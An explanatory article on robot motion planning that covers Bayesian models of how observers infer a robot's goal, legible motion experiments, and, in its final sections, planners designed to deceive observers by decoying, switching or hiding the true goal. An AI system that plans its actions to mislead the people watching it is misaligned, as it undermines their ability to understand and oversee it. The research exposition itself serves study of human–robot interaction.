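# Legible and deceptive motion as one objective with opposite signs

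## How an observer infers a goal from movement

Legible motion lets a watcher work out quickly and confidently which goal the mover is heading for. Deceptive motion keeps the watcher from believing in the true goal, either by making a wrong goal seem more likely or by leaving the watcher undecided. Researchers in human–robot interaction and automated planning (computing courses of action for machines) build both on an observer model, a mathematical model of how a watcher guesses the goal from the movement so far. A planner can use this model to search for movements that make the right guess likely or, with a small change, unlikely. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, calls deception the "most direct extension" of the legible case.

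How closely the two kinds of motion mirror each other depends on what the observer model contains, so the model has to come first.

### Two bottles and an assumption of efficiency

Two bottles stand on a table, and a robot starts to reach for one of them. A person watching wants to know which one, perhaps to reach for the other. The bottles are the candidate goals, which are the goals the observer (the person) thinks the agent (the robot) may have. After each bit of movement, the observer gives each candidate a probability, called the posterior, based on the movement so far.

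The movement alone does not determine the posterior, since a few centimetres of reaching are compatible with either bottle and with many other goals. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call this an inverse problem and argue that an observer can solve it only by making further assumptions. In their running example, an onlooker thinks a woman in a kitchen is making instant coffee, then sees her reach for the tea bags and decides she is making tea. The switch makes sense only because reaching for tea bags would be a poor way to make coffee.

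To infer a goal from movement, an observer relies mainly on the assumption that the agent acts efficiently. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, proposed that one-year-olds already interpret actions through a principle of rational action, which holds that an action brings about its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. On this account, infants only have to relate the action, the end state and the obstacles to one another, and need not attribute beliefs or desires to the agent. Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, summarises the experiments behind the proposal, some of which test which actions violate infants' expectations. Liu and Spelke (2016) accept that five-year-olds assume people plan their actions for the greatest benefit, but treat the origins of that ability as an open question.

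Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. Their observer models an agent as picking actions that reach its goal efficiently in a given layout, with some noise. To infer the goal, the observer inverts this model with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The probability of a goal given the actions is proportional to the probability of the actions given the goal, times the goal's prior probability (its probability before the actions were observed).

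In one experiment, 16 people from MIT's subject pool watched a small circle move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The circle left a trail so that viewers didn't have to remember its route. The animation paused at several points, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the circle went around the wall instead of through the gap, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where its latest moves fitted both goals equally well. In effect, they reasoned that an agent heading for B would have taken the short cut.

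Overall, people's ratings correlated at 0.82 with a model in which the agent keeps one fixed goal and at 0.97 with a model in which the goal may change along the way. But a crude rule that uses only the last move reached 0.96, so most of the mazes did not distinguish careful inference from a shortcut. The better evidence for inverse planning comes from the minority of trials like the one with the gap, where the crude rule gave A and B about equal ratings and people did not. The fixed-goal model did worst of the four that Baker and colleagues compared, and the observer model in most work on legible motion also assumes a fixed goal. However, they deliberately included paths that look like a change of mind, which a robot arm reaching for a bottle will seldom produce by accident.

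### From costs to a formula

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, applied this approach to robots. A robot arm moves continuously through a space with many dimensions, so their observer has to judge stretches of path, whereas Baker's viewers judged steps on a grid. Dragan and Srinivasa cite evidence that people also expect robots to move efficiently, and they express this expectation as a cost $C$, a number assigned to each path, which is lower for paths the observer would find more efficient. Path length is the simplest example, but their planner used the squared speed added up over the movement, which is lowest for a straight line at constant speed.

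Dragan supposes that the observer expects the agent's paths to have an average cost a little above the minimum, and assumes nothing else about them. The probability distribution that adds no further assumptions is the one with maximum entropy, which makes a path's probability proportional to $\exp(-C)$, where $C$ is its cost. Slightly inefficient paths are therefore slightly less likely than the most efficient one, and very inefficient paths are very unlikely but still possible.

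Suppose an observer watches the agent move from $S$ to $Q$. If the goal is $G$, the probability of this stretch is the total weight of the paths from $S$ to $G$ that begin with it, divided by the total weight of all paths from $S$ to $G$, where a path with cost $C$ has weight $\exp(-C)$. Because costs add along a path, the numerator is the weight of the observed stretch times the summed weight of all paths from $Q$ to $G$.

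In a space with many dimensions both sums are too expensive to compute. Dragan and Srinivasa replace each with a single term for its cheapest path (Laplace's method, which works because the cheap paths carry most of the weight). Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(G \mid \text{path from } S \text{ to } Q) \;\propto\; \exp\big(-C(\text{path so far}) - V_G(Q) + V_G(S)\big)\,P(G)$$

Here $P(G)$ is the prior, and $C(\text{path so far})$ is the cost of the path from $S$ to $Q$. $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from the agent's current position $Q$, and $V_G(S)$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from the start $S$. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and divides each result by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

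The exponent measures the extra cost that the agent has committed itself to if $G$ is the goal. This is the cost of its movement so far, plus the minimum cost of reaching $G$ from where it is now, minus the minimum cost of the whole trip. The more extra cost a goal implies, the less the observer believes in it. As Dragan explains, if the agent seems to be taking a far costlier route to a goal than it had to, it probably does not intend that goal.

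### What drops out

This explanation is right about the exponent and slightly misleading about the posterior. The cost of the path so far is the same number whichever goal the observer has in mind. It multiplies the result for bottle A and the result for bottle B by the same factor, and when the observer divides by the total, the factor disappears:

$$P(G \mid \text{path from } S \text{ to } Q) \;=\; \frac{\exp\big(V_G(S) - V_G(Q)\big)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} \exp\big(V_{G'}(S) - V_{G'}(Q)\big)\,P(G')}$$

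The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate goals $G'$. The cost of the path so far cancels, leaving only the progress toward each goal, measured by how much the cost of reaching it has fallen since the start. The algebra that Dragan and Srinivasa use to improve a path step by step contains only this difference.

The observer therefore cannot notice that a detour was odd. If the hand wanders around the table before arriving at $Q$, the posterior is the same as if it had gone there directly. A detour counts as evidence only when it is more wasteful for one candidate goal than for another, as with the gap in the maze. An agent that goes round the wall has made as much progress towards A as it could, but less towards B than it could have made with the same effort, because the most efficient route to B ran through the gap. The formula therefore favours A, as people did.

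The cancellation requires the same cost function for every goal. Dragan's derivation starts more generally, with a separate cost function for each goal. If the observer expected the hand to move slowly towards a full bottle and fast towards an empty one, the cost of the movement so far would depend on the goal and would stay in the formula.

### A worked example

The hand starts at $(0,0)$, with bottle A at $(-3,4)$ and bottle B at $(3,4)$, each 5 units away. The observer initially considers both bottles equally likely to be the goal, and the cost of a movement is its path length. The hand then moves one unit straight towards B, to $(0.6, 0.8)$.

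| Goal | Cheapest cost from the start | Cheapest cost from (0.6, 0.8) | Progress | exp(progress) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 4.82 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.31 |
| B | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 0.69 |

So the observer gives B a probability of 0.69. The probability isn't higher because both bottles lie ahead of the hand, so a step straight toward B also brings the hand a little closer to A. The posterior for B reaches 0.998 when the hand arrives there. If the hand had moved straight up the middle, the posterior would have stayed at 0.5. Whenever the priors are equal, the posterior depends only on how much farther the hand is from one bottle than from the other, so the positions that give the same posterior lie on one branch of a hyperbola with the bottles as its foci.

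Suppose instead that the hand reaches $(0.6, 0.8)$ by a loop 7 units long. Before the division, the results for A and B are both about 400 times smaller than for the direct step, so B still has 0.69 after it.

These figures depend on the observer's prior and on how strictly the observer expects efficiency. An observer who began 70% sure of A would give B a probability of 0.49 after the same step. Baker and colleagues control the expectation of efficiency with a parameter, $\beta$, that multiplies the cost, and the formula above in effect sets it to 1. With $\beta = 2$ the single step towards B would yield 0.84, and with $\beta = 0.5$ only 0.60. Replacing each sum with its lowest-cost path gives exactly this formula when the cost is quadratic, as squared speed is, but path length is not quadratic. For path length, the formula is best taken as a rule the observer follows, which is enough for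 an example readers can check by hand.

### What the observer takes for granted

The observer at the table knows that the hand will take either A or B. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that earlier models of legible motion also limit the observer to a known set of goals, so even very roundabout routes raise no doubt in her. They add a hypothesis, "none of the goals I considered", under which every path has the same low probability. The length of the path then affects the inference again. In the example, let the extra hypothesis carry a fixed weight of 0.01, on a scale where a perfectly efficient path to B has weight 1. After the direct step, the observer gives the extra hypothesis a probability of less than 1%. After the 7-unit loop she gives it 74%, although B is still ahead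 of A by the same ratio as before. Real people seem closer to this observer than to one who considers only A and B. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that someone who sees a very strange movement may decide that the robot is malfunctioning or has some other goal.

The observer also has a full view of the path, although the formula uses only the starting point and the current position because the past cost has dropped out. If she can't see both positions clearly, her posterior will differ from the one the robot computes for her. This happens if a box hides the hand for the first half of its reach, or if she looks along the table so that left and right are hard to tell apart.

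The inference also assumes that robot and observer share the same cost $C$, which is probably the weakest assumption for a complicated machine. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without technical training how they thought HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, would reach for one of two objects, and got five different answers. One expected the hand to swing wide because it was too big to pass the other object safely. Another thought the robot would move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. Five people are too few to measure how widely expectations vary, but a single $C$ did not describe all of them. Most people do expect a dot on a screen to move in a straight line, and the example with the two bottles is closer to that case.

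Finally, she assumes that the hand is moving efficiently towards one of the bottles, and does not suspect that the robot might be choosing its path to influence what she infers. Such an observer is called naive. Sreedharan and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly. In their work, the person may have expectations about the agent but none about its ability to model her, so the mathematics does not need to include beliefs about beliefs. A person who knew that the robot sometimes misleads on purpose could take the same step to $(0.6, 0.8)$ as evidence for A.

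## Legible motion and how it differs from predictable motion

So far the observer has inferred the goal from the movement. She can also reason from the goal to the movement. If she knows that the hand is heading for bottle B, she can picture the path it will take. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines one property of motion for each direction of inference. Legible motion lets her infer the goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what she would expect once she knows the goal.

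A robot can move as people expect without making its intentions clear, so predictable motion isn't always legible, although roboticists had often assumed it was. Dragan and Srinivasa use handwriting to explain the difference. People write clearly, with some effort, when someone else has to read the result, but use their usual scrawl in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl, although it is harder to read.

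In the observer model, the most predictable path is the one with the highest probability given the goal, which is the most efficient path. The most legible path is the one that gives the true goal the highest posterior probability. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, point out that the two coincide when efficient movement towards the true goal would be very unlikely under any other goal. This happens when a robot in a corridor is heading for one of the two ends. When the possible goals are two bottles side by side, the two paths differ.

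### The price of early certainty

In the worked example, moving one unit straight towards B raised B's posterior to 0.69. If the hand instead moves its first unit sideways, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, it gets further from A, and B's posterior rises to 0.77. But the whole trip is now 5.47 units long instead of 5, and an observer who knew that B was the goal would not have expected the sideways start.

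To compare whole paths, Dragan and Srinivasa average the posterior of the true goal over the movement and give the early moments more weight:

$$\text{legibility} \;=\; \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \text{path up to time } t)\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

Here $G^*$ is the true goal and $T$ is the duration of the movement. The weight $T-t$ is largest at the start and falls to zero on arrival, so the first half of the movement carries three quarters of the total weight. This weighting represents the word "quickly" in the definition. Any path makes its goal obvious when it arrives, so certainty at that point should add nothing to the score. Dragan and Srinivasa offer this weight as an example, and a different one would shift the exaggeration to an earlier or later part of the path. They score predictability as $\exp(-C)$, which falls exponentially as the cost $C$ rises.

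The table compares three ways of reaching B in the same total time, each at constant speed, with path length as the cost.

| Path to B | Length | Predictability relative to the straight path | Posterior for B after a fifth of the time | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Via (1, 0) | 5.47 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Via (3, 0) | 7.00 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

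The gains in legibility are modest here because the bottles are far apart. Even on the straight path, the observer gives B a probability of 0.92 by the halfway point. If the bottles were closer together, the straight path would be ambiguous for longer and a detour would increase legibility more.

### How a planner improves a path

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) gives a method for finding a path with a high legibility score. The planner starts with the most predictable path, stored as a list of points, and calculates which small shift of each point would raise the score fastest. It moves the points slightly in those directions, spreads each shift along the rest of the path to keep it smooth, and repeats.

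For two equally likely goals A and B, where B is the true goal and $P$ is its posterior, the push on the point $Q$ that the hand reaches at time $t$ is proportional to

$$P\,(1-P)\,(T-t)\,\nabla\big(V_A(Q) - V_B(Q)\big)$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is largest when the observer is undecided, and $T-t$ is largest early on, so the planner changes the early, ambiguous part of the path most. The last factor gives the direction in which the cost of reaching A rises relative to the cost of reaching B. When the cost is squared speed, this direction is the same everywhere, parallel to the line from A to B. The planner therefore bends the path away from A, and the hand swings out to the right before it curves in to B.

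Animators call this technique exaggeration and count it among their 12 classic principles. In Dragan and Srinivasa's planner, it follows from maximizing the score and did not have to be programmed in. The score also produces less familiar results. If three objects stand in a row and the robot wants the middle one, the straight path is already the most legible, because a bend to either side would suggest a neighbour. If there is an obstacle on the far side of the true goal, the planner will move the hand closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, to keep the hand away from the other goal. Because the method improves the path step by step, it can stop at one that no small change improves, even though a quite different path would score higher.

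### The 2013 experiments

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested whether the conflict also exists for people. They filmed or animated three characters (a dot on a screen, the robot HERB and a human) reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. For each character they prepared one path with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score. HERB's more predictable path scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while its more legible path scored 0.42 and 0.67. They slowed the videos down, gave HERB the same timing and finger movements in both versions, and cropped out the human's head so that gaze could not reveal the goal.

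The study recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them between two tests. In the predictability test, people drew the path they expected, then watched both videos of one character and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched that path. In the legibility test, each person watched a single video and stopped it as soon as they knew the goal. Correct guesses scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong guesses scored 0.

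Dragan and Srinivasa report that people rated the predictable paths 0.8 points closer to their expectations on average. In the legibility test, the legible paths scored 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would score about 2.5. Both differences are statistically significant but small, because the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's scores in each test.

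The results also varied by character. The results for the dot matched the theory. For HERB, people found the legible path at least as predictable as the one planned to be predictable, and their drawings were split between straight lines and curves. This fits the five interviews, in which everyone expected HERB to reach in a different way, and it suggests that the planner had the wrong cost function for HERB. For the human, Dragan and Srinivasa say that people expected the predictable path more, but they report a p-value of 0.28, which would mean no significant difference and may be a misprint. The legible path also helped less when a human performed it. People guessed the human's goal accurately but waited longer to answer, perhaps because their expectations about human movement are so firm that even a slightly odd reach makes them hesitate. The experiments do show a conflict between the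 two properties, but the evidence is clear only for the dot.

A wrong cost function is a problem for every planner of this kind. In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) note that researchers usually write the observer model by hand, and propose instead training a neural network on people's guesses about where a robot is going. They have not shown that this captures real observers, because in their experiments the network learned to imitate four existing hand-written scores in a simulator. Legible motion does seem to help people working next to a robot, as well as people watching videos of it. Dragan reports in her thesis that predictable and legible motion improved performance on a shared physical task and raised people's trust and comfort.

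### How far exaggeration can go

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with two goals and squared speed as the cost, bending the path further always raises the legibility score slightly, so a planner left running will produce increasingly roundabout movements. The score doesn't penalize these detours because the cost of the path so far cancels out of the observer's posterior.

Real observers do object, so Dragan and Srinivasa cap the total cost $C$. They call the set of paths under the cap the trust region because they trust the observer model to describe people there. The planner improves the path as before until the path's cost reaches the cap. From then on, it removes the part of each step that would raise the cost.

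To find where to set the cap, Dragan and Srinivasa made seven videos of the dot, one with the straight path and six with caps that doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people, each of whom watched one video and stopped it when they knew the goal, and 297 gave usable answers. Legibility rose significantly up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off. Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that it would fall again at high caps, but it did not in this study.

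The measure of legibility may have hidden the decline. With a very high cap, the dot's first move was so pronounced that most people stopped the video almost at once, so their scores could not reflect anything later. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the whole first half of a video with the straight path, the cap of 40 or the cap of 320, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Success rate and confidence were both highest at 40. People who saw the most exaggerated path were also much more inclined to believe the dot was going to neither goal, an option the observer model leaves out.

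The claim that too much exaggeration confuses people therefore rests on the follow-up, which had about 30 people per video. The larger study supports a weaker but still useful claim, that exaggeration beyond a certain point brings no further benefit. The value of 40 is specific to this layout and cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa leave open how a robot should choose the cap elsewhere, but suggest that it could learn the cap from the user or base it on how ambiguous the scene is. Their results for the human character suggest a lower cap where people have firmer expectations.

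### An observer with a point of view

An observer looking along the table sees one bottle behind the other and can barely see a swing to the right. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa keep the formula but project the path and the goals onto the flat image that the observer sees, and compute the cost there. From the side, the farther bottle appears higher in the image, so the planner exaggerates the motion upwards. The resulting path is less legible than the ordinary one to someone looking down from above.

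In a test with 196 people who saw the dot from the side, the adapted path scored significantly higher, though not by much ($p = 0.04$). Scores for both paths fell near the end, when the dot came down towards the bottle, and several people said it seemed to be changing goals. The difference was larger with a simulated robot arm. Viewers named the right goal 44% of the time when the planner had allowed for their viewpoint and 20% of the time when it had not. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the earlier tests, both rates are below the 50% expected from guessing, and in the 20% case a path designed to signal the goal led most of these viewers to choose the wrong bottle.

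Nikolaidis and colleagues also consider an object that hides part of the path. The hand's movements cannot affect what the observer infers while it is out of sight, so the planner moves it roughly straight through the hidden stretch and exaggerates the motion only where she can see it. When the hand reappears, the model gives the same posterior as if she had seen everything, because only the start and the current position matter. A test with 94 people, who watched a moving dot, supports this. The planner sent the dot through a small window in the hidden region, and people who saw it there did better than those whose dot had missed the window, but the gap nearly closed once the dot was back in full view.

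### People who are walking, or distracted

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway is also moving, and may be looking at a phone. Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long and asked 45 people to walk back and forth, placing stickers at each end, while a robot travelled the opposite way. Each person met the robot under five control methods. One made the robot's destination legible, which in a corridor just means moving efficiently. Another signalled a passing side fixed at random beforehand. A third chose the side the walker seemed less likely to take and updated that choice as they moved. A fourth, an existing method called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging. The fifth only avoided collisions, without signalling.

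A second group of 45 people did the same task while listening to a passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered only the two adaptive methods and the method without signalling. The table shows the undistracted walkers' ratings of the robot's competence, and how long before their closest approach walker and robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance.

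| Control method | Competence (out of 9) | Settled in advance, attentive walkers | Settled in advance, distracted walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Passing side, adaptive | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| Passing side, fixed | 5.05 | 1.22 s | – |
| No signalling | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | – |

Signalling the destination did not help the walkers, because they already knew which end the robot was going to and needed to know on which side it would pass. A planner can therefore maximise the legibility score and still not help the observer if its candidate goals are not the ones the observer is unsure about.

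For the adaptive methods, it is hard to separate the effect of signalling from that of politeness, because a robot that responds to the walker also gets out of the way more. The fixed method is a better test of signalling alone. It picked its side at random, often not the side people normally used, yet walkers settled the encounter about a second earlier than with no signalling. Goyal and colleagues added this timing measure after the experiment, as an exploratory analysis. When they asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, the answers did not differ significantly between the methods.

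The researchers model distraction with a parameter that divides the cost in the observer's formula. As the parameter grows, the posterior flattens until the observer considers every goal equally likely, whatever the robot does. They expected legible motion to matter more for distracted people, but found no evidence that it did. Distracted walkers rated all three methods about the same, though they changed speed significantly more gently around the robot using Social Momentum than around the one that did no signalling. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, so the test put little strain on divided attention.

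### Showing a belief about someone else's goal

In the work described so far, the robot has a goal and the observer has to guess it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses these roles. A person with a motor impairment steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot infers from the commands which object the person wants and helps them reach it. The person can't see whether the robot has inferred correctly. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help towards one looks just like efficient help towards the other, so the person keeps steering even when they could let go.

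The robot therefore moves in a way that shows which goal it currently thinks most likely. Since the person may change course at any moment, it can't plan a whole path in advance, and it chooses one action at a time. Liu and colleagues score each action $a$ by

$$\log \pi(a \mid \theta^*) \;-\; \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} \pi(a \mid \theta)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the goal the robot has inferred and $\pi(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a person heading for goal $\theta$ would take that action. An action scores well if it would be much more likely for the inferred goal than for the goal most easily confused with it. The robot adds this score, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to a measure of how close the action brings it to the goal.

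In a simulation with 20 participants, Liu and colleagues paused each trial halfway and asked participants which goal the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were right in 54% of trials, which is about chance. With a medium weight on legibility they were right in 96%, and with a high weight in 99%. The high weight made the robot's behaviour even more intuitive, but people did not rate the collaboration any better, and some found the robot too assertive. In a study with a real arm and 15 participants, legible assistance reduced the effort people put into steering by 27% but increased the average task time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

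This changes what an observer learns by reading the movement correctly. In the earlier experiments, she learned where the robot would end up. Here she learns what the robot has inferred, which may be wrong, and legible motion should help her notice the mistake early. Liu and colleagues did not test how people cope when the robot is confidently wrong. They acknowledge that a wrong inference could become harder to ignore in that case, because their robot takes more control as its confidence grows. Close to the goal and at full confidence, it gives the person's commands a weight of only 20%.

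## Deceptive motion: misleading, hiding and switching

A robot that confidently shows a wrong inference misinforms its user by accident, but designers can also build a planner whose objective is to leave the observer wrong or unsure. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa worked out how to do this in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014) and extended the work in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015). They define deceptive motion as motion that tricks the observer into believing that the robot isn't heading for its actual goal.

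Read strictly, this definition excludes some of the motion that Dragan and colleagues study. They count "hiding information altogether" as deception, and one of their objectives leaves the observer giving bottles A and B a probability of 0.5 each. She doesn't know which bottle the hand is reaching for, so she doesn't believe that it is avoiding B. In the wider sense that fits their work, deceptive motion covers both misleading the observer towards a wrong goal (a decoy) and hiding the true goal from her.

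The difference between misleading and hiding matters when an observer has to act on a guess. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places, while an enemy watches the route and waits to send an assassin. Misleading the enemy sends the assassin to the wrong place, whereas only hiding the destination leaves the enemy to guess, and the guess may be right.

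### Showing the false and hiding the true

The distinction comes from the study of war and conjuring. *Cheating and Deception* (Bell and Whaley, 1982) divides all deception into "hiding the real" and "showing the false", and splits each into three forms. Three of the six forms also appear in the work on motion. Masking makes a thing blend into its background. Dazzling confuses a victim who already knows the thing is there. In 1944, for example, the Germans were bound to notice that General Patton's Third Army was moving, so Patton's planners sent movement orders to five "armies", only one of which was real. Decoying offers the victim a false alternative, as when a quarterback looks left and runs right.

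In their summary table, Bell and Whaley write that dazzling reduces the certainty of an existing pattern, while decoying supplies another pattern and increases its certainty. In the observer model, these correspond directly to hiding, which flattens the posterior, and misleading, which concentrates it on the wrong goal. Bell and Whaley also hold that showing always involves hiding, because displaying something false requires concealing what is true.

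Masters and Sardina call showing the false "simulation" and hiding the true "dissimulation", and define both for an agent moving across a map. A step is truthful if the true goal has a higher posterior probability than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. A step simulates if some wrong goal has a higher posterior than the true one, and dissimulates if some wrong goal has a posterior at least as high. So every step that simulates also dissimulates, as in Bell and Whaley's scheme.

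Under these yes-or-no definitions, a step counts as hiding alone only when the true goal is exactly as probable as its strongest rival. If the observer gives B a probability of 0.51 and A 0.49, the step counts as truthful, although she has learned almost nothing. Masters and Sardina therefore also measure the degree of each. They measure simulation as the probability of the most likely wrong goal minus that of the true one, and dissimulation as the entropy of the posterior, a standard measure of how evenly it is spread. With two goals at 0.5 each, simulation is 0 and entropy is 1 bit, its maximum. If the decoy has 0.9, simulation rises to 0.8 and entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so a planner that misleads the observer more strongly also leaves her less uncertain.

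### Four objectives

Dragan and colleagues write deception as an optimisation over whole paths, using the same observer model as for legible motion. Let $P_t(G)$ be the posterior of goal $G$ after the observer has seen the path up to time $t$, with $G^*$ again as the true goal. The most general objective makes the true goal look as unlikely as possible throughout:

$$\min \int P_t(G^*)\,dt$$

This objective lowers the observer's belief in the true goal without specifying which other objects she should consider more likely. With three objects on the table, she may come to believe that one wrong object is the goal or divide her belief between the two wrong objects.

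Exaggeration fixes the decoy $G_D$ in advance and makes it look as likely as possible:

$$\max \int P_t(G_D)\,dt$$

With only two candidate goals, this is the same problem as the first, and it is also legible motion aimed at the wrong goal. The path swings towards the decoy, passes just below it and then turns to the true goal.

For switching, the designer chooses a schedule $\sigma(t)$ that names the goal to convey at each moment:

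$$\max \int P_t(\sigma(t))\,dt$$

Under the default schedule, the motion conveys the decoy in the first and third quarters and the true goal in the second and fourth, so the path weaves from side to side. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the conveyed goal as chosen at random at each step, but the 2015 planner uses a fixed schedule. Dragan and colleagues compare switching to dazzling. Switching misleads for part of the time and informs for the rest, and any hiding comes from the contradiction between the two.

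The ambiguous objective keeps the true goal level with its strongest rival $G'$:

$$\min \int \big|P_t(G^*) - P_t(G')\big|\,dt$$

When two bottles are equally far away, the hand moves up the middle and turns toward one only at the end. This is masking, because the movement up to that point favours neither bottle. With more than two goals, a small gap between the two most probable goals doesn't hide the true goal among all of them. Posteriors of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 satisfy the objective perfectly, even though the observer thinks the third goal is unlikely. Yammanuru and colleagues instead penalise the average gap between the true goal and all the others, which favours a probability of one third for each of three goals. Dragan and colleagues mention maximising the entropy of the posterior as another option.

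Exaggeration and ambiguity can also be used with a moving false goal. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) simulates a false goal that travels in a straight line while the true goal stays still. The ambiguous agent follows the line midway between the two goals as it shifts, and the exaggerating agent steers toward the false goal as it moves. Both eventually turn to the true goal.

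Dragan and colleagues optimize these objectives with the same step-by-step method they use for legible motion. Its smoothing speeds up the search but also rules out abrupt turns and sudden changes of speed, both of which would be useful for deceiving someone.

### How close the agent can get

An observer who sees the whole movement will learn the true goal when the agent stops there. Masters and Sardina ask how near the agent can get before its path reveals the goal. They call the final deceptive step on a path its last deceptive point, and they show that on any path this point can be no closer to the true goal than a certain radius, which depends only on the layout.

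To estimate the radius, they take a point on the cheapest route between the decoy and the true goal. Let $a$ be the cheapest cost from the start to the true goal, $b$ the cheapest cost from the start to the decoy, and $c$ the cheapest cost between the two goals. The observer is evenly divided where the agent has made equal progress towards both, and this happens at a distance from the true goal of

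$$\beta = \frac{c + a - b}{2}$$

With several decoys, the smallest $\beta$ applies. In the two-bottle example, both bottles are 5 units from the start and 6 units apart, so $\beta$ is 3. Once the hand is within 3 units of B, the observer will consider B the likelier goal whatever route it took. The table compares four ways of reaching B at constant speed, with path length as the cost.

| Path to B | Length | Average posterior of B | Distance from B when B takes the lead |
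|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5.00 | 0.85 | 5.00 |
| Up the middle to (0, 4), then across | 7.00 | 0.66 | 3.00 |
| Towards A as far as (−2, 3), then across | 8.70 | 0.44 | 3.06 |
| All the way to A, then across | 11.00 | 0.34 | 3.00 |

The path up the middle gets as close to B as any path can before the observer favours B. The trip by way of A is 4 units longer and gets no closer before that happens. Dragan's first objective minimises the average posterior, and on that measure the trip by way of A does much better. It convinces the observer of the wrong bottle, and because the trip is longer, the revealing last 3 units are a smaller share of it. An agent that circled A for an hour would bring the average close to zero without getting any nearer to B. Masters and Sardina distinguish "deceiving longer" from "deceiving further" for this reason. A designer's choice between them depends on whether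 the opponent needs time to react or only has to be in the right place at the end.

Masters and Sardina compared several planners on 50 problems set on video-game maps, each with three extra candidate goals. They checked every path at intervals up to the radius, beyond which no path can deceive. The simplest misleading strategy goes to the decoy first and then to the true goal. It deceived the observer model at every check, but its paths were on average 74% longer than the shortest ones. Another strategy heads straight for the last point where deception is possible. Its paths were only 14% longer than the shortest, but between 8% and 38% of them were truthful at any given check. When the planner also avoided every truthful point, it deceived the model at every check with paths 15% longer than the shortest. These paths took far longer to compute, mainly because the planner computed the posterior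 at each point during the search.

So a deceptive path doesn't have to be long. But the observer in this test was a formula, and Masters and Sardina acknowledge that a person would respond differently to the simplest strategy. A person who sees the agent reach the decoy and carry on knows at once that the decoy isn't the goal. The formula uses only the agent's current position, so it gives the decoy a higher probability than the true goal until the agent is halfway to the true goal.

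### What people do when asked to deceive

Dragan and colleagues began by asking people how a robot should deceive. Six novices, aged 19 to 67, and a senior animation designer drew paths for a dot on a screen by placing points along the route. The first of the 11 layouts had two goals close together, at equal distances from the start. Others changed the scale, moved the goals or put one behind the other, and the last two had three goals. For each layout, the novices first drew the path they would normally expect, which was always a straight line, then drew a deceptive path and explained it, including how fast the dot should move.

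In the layouts with two goals, 67% of the novices' deceptive paths exaggerated towards the decoy. Most of these went over the top of it, and many circled it first, which some people described as hovering. The rest took the shorter way underneath, as the planner does. Another 14% switched between the goals, about 5% stayed ambiguous, and 7% went directly to the decoy and then to the true goal. With three goals, some people moved the dot as if it were going to one wrong goal, then the other, before taking it to the true one. None of the planner's standard objectives covers that plan, although a suitable switching schedule could imitate it.

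The animator moved the dot sideways until it was in line with the decoy, sent it almost all the way there, and turned it at the last moment. He also drew a path that stayed ambiguous for most of its length, but judged it less deceptive because the viewer would believe in the wrong goal for less time and with less confidence. The observer model supports his ranking. The posterior probability it assigns to the true goal stays lowest for exaggerated paths, hovers around 0.5 for ambiguous ones, and rises whenever a switching path conveys the true goal.

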